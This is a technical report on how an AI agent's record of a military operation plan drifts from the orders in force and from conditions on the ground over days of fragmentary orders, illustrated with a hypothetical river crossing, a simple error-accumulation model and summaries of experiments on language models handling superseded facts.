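# State drift in military plans kept by AI agents over days of changing orders

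## How a military plan changes during an operation, and what an agent must keep track of

State drift occurs when an AI agent's record of a military plan, after repeated revisions, no longer matches the plan that units must now carry out or the situation on the ground. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps with tools and notes, without a person directing each step. During an operation, new orders arrive every day and reports arrive at all hours. Staff officers spend much of their time working each one into the plan before the next arrives, and an agent might take over this work.

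No published test appears to have had a single AI agent maintain a single military plan through days of amending orders. Related evidence comes from experiments that give language models changing facts, long simulations, tests on military planning tasks, exercises, and cases in which people or machines acted on outdated information. Judging how well this evidence applies requires knowing how a plan changes and what a correct record of it would look like. Most of the terms for describing both come from US Army doctrine.

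### Orders that state only what has changed

An operation order is the full written order for an operation. US forces write it in five paragraphs. "Situation" covers the enemy, friendly forces and the ground. "Mission" gives the task and its purpose. "Execution" gives each unit's tasks and timings. "Sustainment" covers fuel, ammunition, repair and medical care. "Command and signal" states who commands, from where, and how everyone communicates. Annexes hold the detail. The Army's manual on the subject is FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, whose latest edition seems to be from November 2024. The more general ADP 5-0, *The Operations Process*, dates from July 2019.

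Once the operation is under way, commanders change the plan by fragmentary order. This is a short order, written or spoken, that states only what has changed from an earlier order. It uses the same five headings, and any part of the earlier order it doesn't mention stays in force. GulfLINK's *fragmentary order*, a glossary page from the Defense Department's Gulf War archive, gives an older department definition in which commanders issue these orders day to day, sometimes in sections.

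This saves time, but as a rule no single document then holds the plan in force, which is the operation order with every later change applied. To find out what a unit must do today, a reader has to start from the operation order and apply each fragmentary order in sequence. Legislatures amend statutes in much the same way. If an act replaces "thirty days" with "sixty days" in section 4, a reader needs section 4 to understand the change. Somebody usually publishes a consolidated text of a statute. A military staff may keep a consolidated copy of its plan too, and an agent that keeps a plan is keeping such a copy. That copy is a working paper. The orders bind the units, so if the copy differs from the orders, the copy is wrong.

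Plans change quickly during an operation. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a Center for Army Lessons Learned paper on planning in large-scale combat operations, draws on observations of division staffs in the Army's large command-post exercises. He describes a daily cycle of meetings in which the staff issues a fragmentary order to turn the latest approved plans into instructions, and the division soon fights from a mixture of the original order and its amendments. Smaller units have little time to reconstruct the current plan. Perez (2025), in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, says lieutenants and sergeants have one to two hours to plan their response to a fragmentary order from above, compared with the four to eight they had in school.

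### What the staff takes to be true

Besides orders, a staff must keep its running estimates up to date. Each section (intelligence, engineers, logistics and so on) maintains one. *Staff Processes in LSCO Pt. 2*, by Villanueva, Harrell and colleagues, quotes ADP 5-0's definition of a running estimate as "the continuous assessment of the current situation", which the section uses to determine whether the operation is going as the commander intends and whether the staff can support what it plans next. The 2022 edition of FM 5-0 says the estimate contains facts, assumptions, the location and strength of friendly units down to two levels below, enemy activity, civil considerations, and conclusions and recommendations with their risks. Villanueva and colleagues add items that a section should track for the whole staff, including scarce equipment such as bridges and the time outside units need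 to bring their equipment into use.

One explanation of why staffs should lead with conclusions uses a sum. If two, four and three are facts and nine is the conclusion, the commander needs the nine, while the staff officer keeps the two, four and three in case someone wants to check the working. The same sum shows why estimates go stale. If the four becomes a five, the nine is wrong, and a record that holds only the nine gives the staff no way to notice. FM 6-0, the Army's manual on staff organization, warns that failing to maintain running estimates may lead to flawed plans or bad decisions, and exercise observers find that staffs often fall short of the standard.

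A plan also rests on unconfirmed assumptions, which planners take as true so that planning can go on and later confirm or drop. *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, in Small Wars Journal, quotes joint doctrine as requiring an assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue". Marshall warns in *Joint Force Quarterly* that planners who cannot understand or manage their assumptions invite serious problems and even "catastrophic failure". In a division staff, Harrell writes, the cell that plans the next few days should use reports and reconnaissance to turn assumptions into "facts or non-facts", and then adjust the plan.

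Assumptions are easy to lose because they tend to drop out of the text when a plan becomes an order. Civil Air Patrol, the civilian auxiliary of the US Air Force, teaches its members that plans contain assumptions and orders contain facts. A staff that follows this rule leaves its assumptions out of its orders. Lower-level planners also commonly treat a higher commander's assumptions as facts. A dozen timings in an order may therefore depend on the assumption that the road will carry loaded trucks, even though that assumption appears nowhere in it. If the road fails, an agent that has only the orders has no record of the assumption to correct.

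A branch is a prepared alternative for the current operation if events change. The Small Wars Journal article recommends identifying branches by asking which assumptions could turn out false. A sequel is a prepared plan for what follows the current operation. Harrell's historical case shows how quickly sequels can be needed. In June 1944 the US 9th Infantry Division, newly landed in Normandy, attacked on 14 June through the lines of another division, seized bridgeheads across the Douve River on 16 June and reached the west coast of the Cotentin Peninsula by 18 June. On 19 June it turned its front by ninety degrees and attacked north towards Cherbourg.

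A modern division has three cells, which control the current fight, prepare the next one and plan the one after that. In Harrell's fictional example, a division is two days into a three-day move through friendly lines. One cell is finishing the order for a river crossing while another plans the defence that will follow it. The same files therefore hold several future plans. Some are drafts that the commanding general has not yet approved, and others are warning orders, which tell units to prepare for a task without yet committing them to it. An agent with access to all of these has to distinguish them from the plan in force. Harrell notes that staff cells often hand over plans by dropping files in a folder, which suggests that the labels will not always help.

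### The agent's notes

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. An operation order with its annexes, a week of amendments and the reports of every staff section will eventually exceed this limit, or at least fill the window with text that no longer applies. Agent memory consists of notes that the surrounding software keeps outside the context window and brings back when the agent needs them. Compaction replaces a long history with a shorter summary, which the model usually writes itself, so that work can continue. The agent then works from the summary, and can return to the original orders only if someone has stored them where it can reach them and it looks them up.

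*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most memory systems aim at recall, which means returning the relevant fact on demand. When a plan keeps changing, an agent must also know which facts are still valid. A search of its notes for "when do we cross?" may well return both an old crossing time and a new one, because they are equally relevant to the question. The agent has to work out which one is superseded, meaning that a later order or fact has replaced it.

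### A river crossing in four amendments

In a hypothetical operation, a division issues an order on day 1 for one of its brigades, several thousand soldiers with their vehicles, to cross a river at site A at 0400 on day 5. The first vehicle should drive onto a floating bridge at that time, and a bridging company of engineers needs six hours to build the bridge. The drive from the brigade's assembly area takes two hours to site A and three hours to site B, which is further along the river.

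The brigade staff works out dependent entries from this. A dependent entry is a part of the plan derived from another part, and the staff must work it out again when that other part changes.

- **Bridging start time.** The crossing time less the building time: 2200 on day 4.
- **Route timings.** The bridge trucks leave two hours before building starts, at 2000 on day 4. The main column leaves two hours before the crossing, at 0200 on day 5.
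- **Fuel point.** Vehicles refuel beside the road to site A. The point opens when the main column sets off.
- **No-fire area.** Friendly artillery may not fire into a circle around site A from the time the engineers start work there.
- **Branch.** If the enemy holds the far bank at site A in strength, the brigade crosses at site B.

Then the amendments arrive. On the afternoon of day 2, order 1 moves the crossing to site B. Order 2, on the morning of day 3, postpones it to 1600 on day 5. That evening order 3 takes away the bridging company and assigns another one. The order gives only the name of the new company. That it needs eight hours to build the bridge, two more than the old one, appears in the engineer section's running estimate. On the morning of day 4, order 4 cancels the postponement. The times after each order are these:

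| After | Site | Crossing | Building takes | Building starts | Bridge trucks leave | Main column leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 order | A | 0400, day 5 | 6 hours | 2200, day 4 | 2000, day 4 | 0200, day 5 |
| Order 1 | B | 0400, day 5 | 6 hours | 2200, day 4 | 1900, day 4 | 0100, day 5 |
| Order 2 | B | 1600, day 5 | 6 hours | 1000, day 5 | 0700, day 5 | 1300, day 5 |
| Order 3 | B | 1600, day 5 | 8 hours | 0800, day 5 | 0500, day 5 | 1300, day 5 |
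| Order 4 | B | 0400, day 5 | 8 hours | 2000, day 4 | 1700, day 4 | 0100, day 5 |

Order 1 changes one word, but that changes every dependent entry except the bridging start time. The fuel point and the no-fire area have to move, and the branch no longer makes sense because its fallback is now the main plan. Harrell wants staffs to request supporting effects 72 to 96 hours before they need them, so requests for a crossing at 0400 on day 5 go out between 0400 on day 1 and 0400 on day 2. By the time order 1 arrives, the staff has already sent other headquarters requests that name site A.

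Order 4 is the hardest to apply, although it may be the shortest. It gives no time, so the agent needs the one that order 2 replaced. That time is lost if the agent wrote 1600 over 0400 on day 3, or if a compacted summary kept only the newer figure. A subtler error is to undo the postponement by restoring the whole record as it stood before order 2. That brings back the right site and crossing time, but also the old bridging company, which order 3 later removed and order 4 does not mention. Building would then start at 2200, the new company would finish at 0600, and the brigade would wait two hours on the bank for a bridge.

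At noon on day 4 a patrol reports that flood water covers the road to site B. No order mentions it. The bridge trucks should leave in five hours. The correct record at that moment looks like this:

| Entry | Value | Rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing site | B | Order 1 | In force |
| Crossing time | 0400, day 5 | Day 1 order; order 4 lifts the postponement | In force |
| Bridging company | The replacement, 8 hours to build | Order 3; engineer running estimate | In force |
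| Road to site B is passable | No | Assumption behind order 1; day 4 report | False |
| Bridge trucks leave | 1700, day 4 | Building start, drive time | In doubt |
| Building starts | 2000, day 4 | Crossing time, building time | In doubt |
| Main column leaves | 0100, day 5 | Crossing time, drive time | In doubt |
| Fuel point | On the road to B, opens 0100, day 5 | Site, column timing | In doubt |
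| No-fire area | Around site B from 2000, day 4 | Site, building start | Stands unless the site or building time changes |
| Branch | None valid | Written for site A | Void; needs rewriting |

The record still shows site B at 0400, because the division has not changed its order and neither the brigade staff nor its agent has the authority to do so. It also shows that the timings that depend on the road probably cannot be met. The staff should next raise that conflict with the division, well before 1700. It should also ask whether the eight hours for the bridge are still right, since they may not be if the river has risen far enough to cover the road, and the staff cannot tell from the patrol's report.

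### Two kinds of divergence

Harrell proposes that a division's daily assessment meeting focus on three questions, including "Where are we at?" and "Where are we supposed to be?" An agent's record can be wrong about either, and the two errors have different causes.

Divergence from the orders occurs when the record omits a change the commander has issued or reflects it wrongly. For example, the record might show a crossing time of 1600 after order 4, or a no-fire area still around site A even though it correctly lists B as the crossing site. Anyone with the complete file of orders and the engineers' estimate can find these errors by reapplying the orders from the start and comparing the result with the record.

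Divergence from the situation occurs when conditions change and no order accounts for the change. An agent could apply all four orders correctly and still send the bridge trucks down a flooded road. Rereading the orders will not expose this error, because every order is consistent with a dry road. The agent would have to compare the patrol's report with an assumption that nobody may have written down. Some of this divergence is unavoidable, because even the best possible record was wrong between the time the water rose and the time the patrol reported it. The fair test of an agent is therefore how it handles the record after the report arrives.

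Correcting one kind of drift can cause the other. Suppose the agent reads about the flood and moves the crossing back to site A in its own notes. Its record may now fit the ground better, but it no longer matches the division's orders, and a unit that acts on it could arrive alone at a site where artillery is free to fire.

Both kinds of drift differ from an error in the first plan because they build up over revision cycles, the rounds in which new orders and reports arrive and somebody updates the plan and the estimates. If the staff had subtracted wrongly on day 1 and written 2300 for the start of bridging, the mistake would have been there before any amendment, and a single test of planning skill could catch it. Drift and early errors can mix, since an early mistake may survive every later update. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know how good the record was on day 1 and how much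 worse it had become by day 4.

The term "state drift" also has a narrower meaning in recent research. Fan and colleagues use it for cases in which an agent acts on a stale or incomplete version of a fact that is present in the text the model is working from. They distinguish this from failures to retrieve the fact, because better retrieval would not fix it, and they report cases even when the model had every fact it needed. The distinction is useful for research on memory systems because the two faults need different repairs, but a brigade needs the wider meaning. An agent that has order 3 in its context and still plans for a six-hour build shows drift in both senses. If compaction has dropped order 3 from its notes, only the wider sense applies, but the engineers still start two hours late.

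## Theory: how outdated entries build up over revision cycles

An agent that revises its record twice a day will sometimes miss a change and sometimes corrupt an entry that should have stayed the same. These errors may accumulate until the record is useless, or they may level off at a tolerable number. The outcome depends on how fast new errors appear and how fast old ones disappear. Simple arithmetic shows how, by tracking the share of entries that are wrong, meaning that they differ from the plan in force, from cycle to cycle.

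### One revision cycle

Let s(t) be the share of wrong entries after cycle t. In the next cycle, orders change a share c of all entries, counting both the entries that an order names and the dependent entries that need reworking. The agent misses each change with chance m. If it applies the change, the new value replaces the old one, whether or not the old one was right. Changed entries therefore contribute c·m to s(t+1).

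The remaining share, 1−c, should stay as it is. But the agent rewrites its record as it goes, and in doing so it corrupts a correct entry with chance e, for instance by copying 0400 as 0440. It may also notice a wrong entry and correct it, with chance r. Wrong entries stay wrong with chance 1−r, and correct entries become wrong with chance e. Together:

s(t+1) = c·m + (1−c)·[s(t)·(1−r) + (1−s(t))·e]

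The split between m and e also appears in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which deliberately plants faults in agents' memories. The paper separates a failed update that leaves a superseded entry active from a summary that differs from the notes it is based on.

The share stops moving when s(t+1) equals s(t). Solving for that value gives the steady level L:

L = [c·m + (1−c)·e] / [1 − (1−c)·(1−r−e)]

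If the record starts out correct, the share of outdated entries after t cycles is L·(1−g^t), where g = (1−c)·(1−r−e). The share approaches L faster when g is smaller.

### Two hundred entries over four days

Suppose a plan has 200 entries and goes through two revision cycles a day for four days. In each cycle, orders change a tenth of the entries (c = 0.1), and the agent misses one change in twenty (m = 0.05) and corrupts two of every thousand untouched entries (e = 0.002). These values are illustrative, not measured.

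| After cycle | Wrong entries, no repair (r = 0) | Wrong entries, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Steady level | 13.4 (6.7%) | 3.7 (1.8%) |

Drift levels off in both columns, even when the agent never corrects anything, because new orders keep replacing old entries, including wrong ones. If e and r are both zero, L equals m whatever the value of c, so a faster operation reaches the same level sooner. Corruption raises the level, most of all for entries that orders seldom change, such as a boundary or a radio frequency that stands for weeks. If nothing overwrites or repairs these entries, they all go wrong eventually.

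The miss rate m and the repair rate r affect the level most. Halving m with no repair lowers it from 6.7% to 4.2%, while raising r to 0.3 lowers it to 1.8%. Without repair, the record takes between six and seven cycles to get halfway to its level, so a four-day operation ends while the number of errors is still rising.

A more common calculation gives a gloomier result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that gets each step right with chance p and fails the whole task at its first mistake, so its chance of success after t steps is p^t. Eight cycles of twenty changes make 160 steps, and with a 5% chance of missing each change, the chance of missing none is less than one in 3,000. The two results are compatible, because the record will almost certainly contain an error by the fourth day but need not contain many. Sinha and colleagues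 offer p^t only as an illustration, since the formula assumes a constant chance of error, independent steps and no self-correction. The recurrence makes the first two assumptions but allows self-correction.

### One miss, several wrong entries

The recurrence treats entries as independent, but the entries in a military plan depend on one another. In the river-crossing example, an order that named only a new crossing site changed nearly every entry that depended on the site.

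Suppose that orders name four of the twenty entries that change in a cycle, and the other sixteen depend on those, four on each. If the agent misses a named change, the four entries that depend on it also stay outdated. If it catches the named change, it may still overlook the dependents, because no order mentions them. If the chance of overlooking each one is 15%, the average miss rate rises from 5% to 16.4%. After eight cycles without repair, about 21 entries are wrong instead of 7.7, and the level rises from 6.7% to 17.9%.

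Repair also gets harder, because somebody has to find each stored entry that the agent derived from a faulty one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the faulty entry from the agent's memory does not by itself remove the entries derived from it.

A relative order, such as "postpone by twelve hours", gives the right time only if the time already on record is right. An agent that applies such an order perfectly to a wrong entry produces another wrong entry, so relative orders don't provide the incidental correction that made drift level off. If every order were relative and r were zero, the share of wrong entries would rise to 100%.

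### Errors that arrive together

An average of one miss per cycle can come from very different patterns of misses. If the agent has an independent 5% chance of missing each of twenty changes, about 36% of cycles have no misses, and the rest usually have one or two. If all twenty changes come from one order, which the agent reads either correctly or entirely wrong, 95% of cycles have no misses, and in the other 5% all twenty entries are wrong. The recurrence gives the same average for both cases.

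The second case is much worse for a brigade. It is also harder to notice, because twenty entries that all rest on yesterday's order agree with each other. A check for contradictions within the record would find a single wrong departure time, but it would miss a route, a fuel point and a no-fire area that all belong to the same abandoned site.

The best evidence on how corruption is distributed comes from document editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. The models made pairs of edits that cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it back in date order, so a perfect editor would return the original. After 20 edits, the three strongest models had lost about 25% of the content on average, or 1.1% to 1.7% per edit. That is five to eight times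 the e of 0.002 used above. With e at 0.01, the count after eight cycles without repair would double, from 7.7 to about 15.5.

This probably overstates e for a staff agent. The edits restructured whole documents, whereas a fragmentary order may change only a few lines, and the similarity score doesn't count wrong entries. Models also improve quickly. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between two OpenAI GPT models released 16 months apart. But giving four of the models file-editing tools lowered their scores by an average of six points.

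The distribution of the losses may matter more than their size. About 80% of the loss came from a few rounds in which a model lost at least a tenth of the document at once, while in other rounds it reproduced the text almost perfectly. By the twentieth edit, 38% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% of runs with GPT 5.4 had at least one such failure. An agent that fails this way could maintain a plan without error for three days and then badly damage a section of it on the fourth.

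### An agent that rereads its own notes

Most of the model's optimism lies in the repair rate r. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits self-correction into detecting an error, locating it, and producing the right answer. An agent that succeeded at each of the three two-thirds of the time would have an r of about 0.3.

Measured repair can be much weaker. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment with errors planted in the memory of an agent that runs on an open model of moderate size. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values and 65% of the omissions remained. If such a dialogue represented four revision cycles, r would be around 0.05 for distortions. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), errors about plans lasted longest in one small model and errors about preferences lasted longest in another, so using a single r for a whole record is a simplification.

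*Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites findings that models asked to correct themselves sometimes turn right answers into wrong ones, so repair can also add errors to a plan. Suppose a review in every cycle fixes 30% of the wrong entries and spoils 1% of the right ones. After eight cycles about 8.1 entries are wrong, slightly more than the 7.7 with no review, because right entries outnumber wrong ones by more than twenty to one. The review would help over a longer operation, where the share of wrong entries falls to 4.1%, but a four-day operation ends too early to benefit.

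Whether a model corrects an error also depends on who appears to have written it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from outside. A simple prompt reduced this average by 89%, and commercial models had a smaller blind spot. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) placed an identical wrong claim either in the model's own reasoning or in a message labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the error in its own reasoning but flagged it in 87% of cases under the memory label. Relabelling helped significantly in 10 of 12 settings, with 30 trials in each.

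This is mildly encouraging for agents that keep notes, since they read those notes back as memory. But Chen and colleagues found that a single instruction to trust the claim without checking removed the models' resistance to it, and software for a staff agent may well tell it to treat its record as authoritative. The errors were also ones that a model can check by reworking the problem. A superseded crossing time of 1600 is as plausible as the correct 0400, and an agent cannot tell which is right by reasoning about its notes.

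Repetition may lower r further. When an agent reads a wrong entry, acts on it and stores the result, two entries then support the mistake. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this loop for stored records of past tasks. Similarly, students in a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues judged statements truer when they had encountered them in earlier sessions, whether or not the statements were true (*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, 2026). The effect seems to vary among language models.

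Errors in an agent's context can also cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and put false sums into the history. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models the rising chance of error as q·(1+k)^(t−1), where q is the chance of error with a clean history and k is the strength of the effect. With q at 5% and k at 0.1, the chance of an error would reach 9.7% by the eighth cycle. The formula is an approximation that nobody has fitted to data. Sinha and colleagues also found that models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected, so k may be close to zero for most current agents, at least for errors within one context window.

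Stored notes may behave differently. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which a store that an agent writes to itself became 99% false without an attacker. After the first step, the agent wrote every false record in good faith from what it had read. The recurrence can reproduce some of this if the chance of corrupting a correct entry grows with the share already wrong, as e + 0.1·s(t). Without repair, the eventual level of wrong entries then rises from 6.7% to about 22%. After eight cycles, however, the count is only 10.3 instead of 7.7, so a four-day test could hardly distinguish a record that will settle from one that will get much worse.

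### The ideal record when nobody sees everything

So far "wrong" has meant different from the plan in force. A staff also needs to know the situation, and it never sees the whole of it. Decision theory has a standard account of the best possible record in these conditions, the belief state. For each possible state of the world, the belief state gives the probability that the world is in that state, given everything the agent has seen and done:

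b(s) = P(state = s | history)

Here s stands for one possible state, not for a share of entries as before. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), whose PoS system has an agent maintain a belief of this kind in words, credits the formal treatment to Kaelbling and colleagues (1998). In the standard theory the belief state is a sufficient statistic. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains this as a lossless summary, meaning that an agent that keeps only the belief can do as well as one that keeps the entire history.

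*Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the update as two steps, in which the agent predicts the new state and then corrects the prediction using what it observes. Suppose a supply road is passable with probability 0.9, and rain gives a passable road a 10% chance of flooding each cycle. After one cycle, prediction lowers the probability to 0.81. A patrol then reports water on the road. If patrols report a real flood 95% of the time and raise a false alarm on a dry road 10% of the time, the probability that the road is passable falls to 0.31. With no patrol, four cycles of rain would lower it from 0.9 to 0.59.

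A plan entry that reads "road passable" stays the same through all of this. The belief state becomes less certain when no reports come in, which shows where a patrol is needed. No staff or agent can compute it for a whole operation, because there are far too many possible states and nobody knows the probabilities. It is still useful as a standard for judging a record, which should at least show what somebody last confirmed and when. A belief written down by a language model does not automatically meet that standard, because it can inherit the agent's wrong assumptions and reasoning errors, as Luo and colleagues note.

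### Dead reckoning

Sailors face the same problem in dead reckoning, where they estimate a ship's present position from its last known position, heading, speed and elapsed time. Each estimate builds on the one before, so errors carry forward. An unnoticed current of half a knot puts the ship 3 nautical miles off after six hours and 12 miles off after a day. More careful arithmetic doesn't help, because the calculation leaves out the current. A fix, meaning a position taken from a landmark, the stars or a satellite, removes the accumulated error. With a fix every six hours, the error from this current never exceeds 3 miles, however long the voyage.

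An agent that writes each version of its record from the previous one carries old errors forward, as in dead reckoning. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem for this. If each update adds at most a fixed error, drift can grow in proportion to the total number of updates, but if the agent checks its memory against an unalterable log every N updates, drift stays in proportion to N. The proof is a sketch and assumes that the check works, which is much of what needs testing. The paper proposes experiments but reports none. In the worked example, an agent that rebuilt its record perfectly from the file of orders once a day would never have more than 2.6 wrong entries, even with r at zero.

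Experiments fit this picture loosely. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the word predictions of small open models moved away from those of GPT-4.1 over conversations of eight to ten turns. The gap fluctuated around a stable level, and reminding the model of its goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smallest Llama model. Laban and colleagues saw no plateau even after 100 edits, although losses slowed. One likely reason for the difference is that Dongre's models could still see the whole conversation, while each edit in Laban's study started from the previous output without access to the original. The two studies also measured different things, and ten turns are too few to rule out slow growth.

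The file of orders can correct a plan's divergence from the orders, but correcting its divergence from the situation requires outside reports. The same recurrence could describe this second divergence, with c as the share of facts that change on the ground and m as the share of those changes that the agent fails to record. But improving the agent can lower m only so far, because some changes go unreported.

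A correction must also rest on evidence independent of the record being corrected. The agent's own summary from yesterday is not independent, and a second agent built on the same model may not be either, because it may misread the same order in the same way. *MemDoctor* gives some idea of how much independent evidence helps. Distorted memories raised the agent's failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else could answer the question, and by 10 points when other records or stored images could.

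### What a tester would have to measure

To replace the illustrative inputs with real ones, a tester would need experienced staff officers to build the correct plan from the same orders after every cycle, and would then compare the agent's record with that plan entry by entry.

| Quantity | What to count |
|---|---|
| Starting errors, s(0) | Wrong entries before the first amendment |
| Share changed, c | Entries that differ between one correct plan and the next, separately for fast-changing and stable parts |
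| Miss rate, m | Changes not in the agent's record, separately for entries that an order names, dependent entries and relative orders |
| Corruption rate, e | Entries that were right, needed no change and became wrong |
| Repair rate, r | Wrong entries put right without a new order, separately with and without access to the original orders |
| Clustering | How many errors in a cycle trace back to the same misreading |
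| Feedback | Whether m and e rise, or r falls, as wrong entries accumulate or recur |
| Reporting delay | Time from a change on the ground to the first report, and from the report to the record |

A single four-day run would give too little data to estimate the rates well. With the inputs used here, it would produce about eight misses and three corruptions, and around five repairs if r were 0.3. Ten runs would produce about thirty corruptions, enough to estimate e to within about a fifth if the errors were independent. But the editing results suggest that errors might come in groups of ten. Thirty corruptions would then amount to only three separate events, and the tester would need many more runs to estimate how often they occur.

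## Controlled experiments with superseded facts and changed instructions

Controlled experiments come closest to measuring how often an agent misses a change. Researchers write a history, change some of its facts or instructions along the way, and then ask a language model for something that depends on the change. Because they wrote the history, they know the right answer, and in most designs they can tell whether a wrong answer is the superseded value or some other mistake. Each experiment tests single answers or short tasks, so the results are evidence of how often a model misses a change and which changes it misses, but not of how misses build up over days.

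### An old and a new version of the same fact

In the simplest case, a model sees an old statement and a newer one that contradicts it. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used a public list of 455 numbered statements with 100 questions about them. Statements with higher numbers are newer and replace any earlier ones they contradict. For 74 of the questions, the list contains both an old answer and a new one. The statements are partly invented. For example, an early one names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one names Thomas Kyd, so the correct answer is Kyd.

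The researchers tested each of the 74 questions in two versions, each with four statements. One version had the newest statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced an unrelated statement with the old one. Both prompts explained the numbering rule. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered all 74 questions correctly without the old statement but only 33 (44.6%) with it. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, fell from 74 to 65 (87.8%). All 50 wrong answers were the old value.

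A staff agent that searches its notes for the crossing time and gets back both 0400 and 1600 is in the same position. Retrieving more notes as a precaution may make matters worse. In another test, a keyword search picked statements for each of 100 questions, up to a set number of tokens, the word fragments that models read. Qwen2.5-7B answered 45 questions correctly when given about four statements per question. When given about 34 statements, it answered 32 correctly, although the newest statement was always among them. On a list five times as long, the score fell from 69 to 58.

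Part of this effect may come from the model's training rather than the age of the statement, because the old values often match what the model learned and the new ones contradict it. For example, one question asks for the capital of France, and the answer changes from Paris to Harare. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of an outdated statement from that of a familiar one. No model has learned in training that a particular brigade crosses at 1600, so an agent may handle crossing times better than these scores suggest. It could still have trouble with entries that have a familiar default. If most published material gives six hours for building a certain bridge, an agent might go back to six after the engineers have reported eight.

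Encouraging the model to answer "unknown" didn't solve the problem. With an earlier prompt that did so, Qwen2.5-7B answered "unknown" to 38 of the 74 questions when given both versions, and it still gave the old value for 27. It also answered "unknown" to 34 questions when given the right answer without the old version.

### Five kinds of outdated answer

A plan can go out of date in ways other than a new value replacing an old one, and StateMemBench, a test built by Fan and colleagues, covers more of them. It has 322 questions on 234 conversations about shopping, personal finance and research projects. Of these conversations, 190 run over 18 sessions and the other 44 over about 38.

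Each conversation starts as a small program that lists rules, values, updates, exceptions and withdrawals. Running the program gives the correct answer. The researchers then apply simple shortcuts, such as trusting the most recent mention or the most frequent one. If a shortcut leads to a different answer, the conversation contains a trap. A language model writes the program out as dialogue, and the researchers record whether the model under test gives the correct answer, the trap answer or something else. In one conversation, a shopper orders 10 packs of snacks a week, works out aloud that two weeks need 20, and later cuts the order to 7 a week. The correct two-week total is then 14, and the trap answer is 20.

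Fan and colleagues sort the traps into five kinds. The table illustrates each with the river crossing from the start of this report and gives the share of correct answers from two models that had the whole conversation in context.

| Kind of trap | What it would look like in the river crossing | GPT-5.4 Nano | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status: a value lapses, but an earlier, more emphatic one sticks | Order 4 lifts the postponement. The agent still gives 1600, which the staff discussed throughout day 3 | 17% | 10% |
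| Salience: nothing has lapsed, but the value mentioned most often wins | Ten reports mention the two-hour drive to site A and one mentions the three-hour drive to site B. The agent allows two hours for site B | 57% | 6% |
| Sequence: a derived value isn't worked out again | After order 3 the agent keeps 1000 on day 5 as the start of building, although the new company needs eight hours | 15% | 6% |
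| Compound: several of these at once | After order 4 the agent restores the 0400 crossing but subtracts the old six hours, so building starts at 2200 | 11% | 9% |
| Anti-trap: the earlier value still holds, and only an over-eager reader changes it | A neighbouring unit reports that it will cross at 0600. No order has changed the brigade's time, but the agent changes it | 62% | 64% |

GPT-5.4 Nano scored highest overall among the models that read the full conversation, at 0.277. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B both scored 0.149. DeepSeek gave the trap answer to 64% of all questions, so most of its errors came from following the shortcut.

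The sequence results matter most for a military plan because so many of its entries depend on others. Fan and colleagues made the task easier by stating every dependency in the conversation, as the shopper does when multiplying ten packs by two weeks, but most models still repeated the old result. The worked example in the previous section assumed that an agent overlooks 15% of dependent entries after catching the named change. These results give no reason to think that figure is too high for small models.

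The researchers selected the conversations for difficulty, keeping one only if Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, gave the trap answer at least three times out of five after reading all of it. This selection partly accounts for the low scores of other small models. The researchers kept anti-trap conversations only if Haiku gave the right answer, which probably explains some of the contrast between the anti-trap row and the others in the table. The table is therefore weak evidence that models rarely change an entry that should stand.

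Fan and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning, ran each test once, and used only small and medium-sized models. The scores help show which kinds of change cause trouble, but a staff agent would face many easy changes along with the hard ones.

### Questions that nobody selected as traps

LongMemEval is a public test of how well models answer questions about long conversations, and its questions were not selected to mislead weak models. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 306 of the questions, along with all the sessions needed to answer them, so that failed searches could not explain its errors. It got 36 wrong. Two language models, one from DeepSeek and one from OpenAI, then classified each failure, and the researchers counted the 16 that both models classified as drift. In ten of the other failures, the model answered a question that the conversation did not settle. Nine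 more answers had the wrong form, and one contained a reasoning error.

Sixteen failures in 306 questions is about 5%, the same as the miss rate assumed in the previous section. The two figures measure different things, since most of the 306 questions don't depend on a single change. Still, the gap between this 5% and the 64% of trap answers in StateMemBench gives some idea of how much selecting hard cases affects the results.

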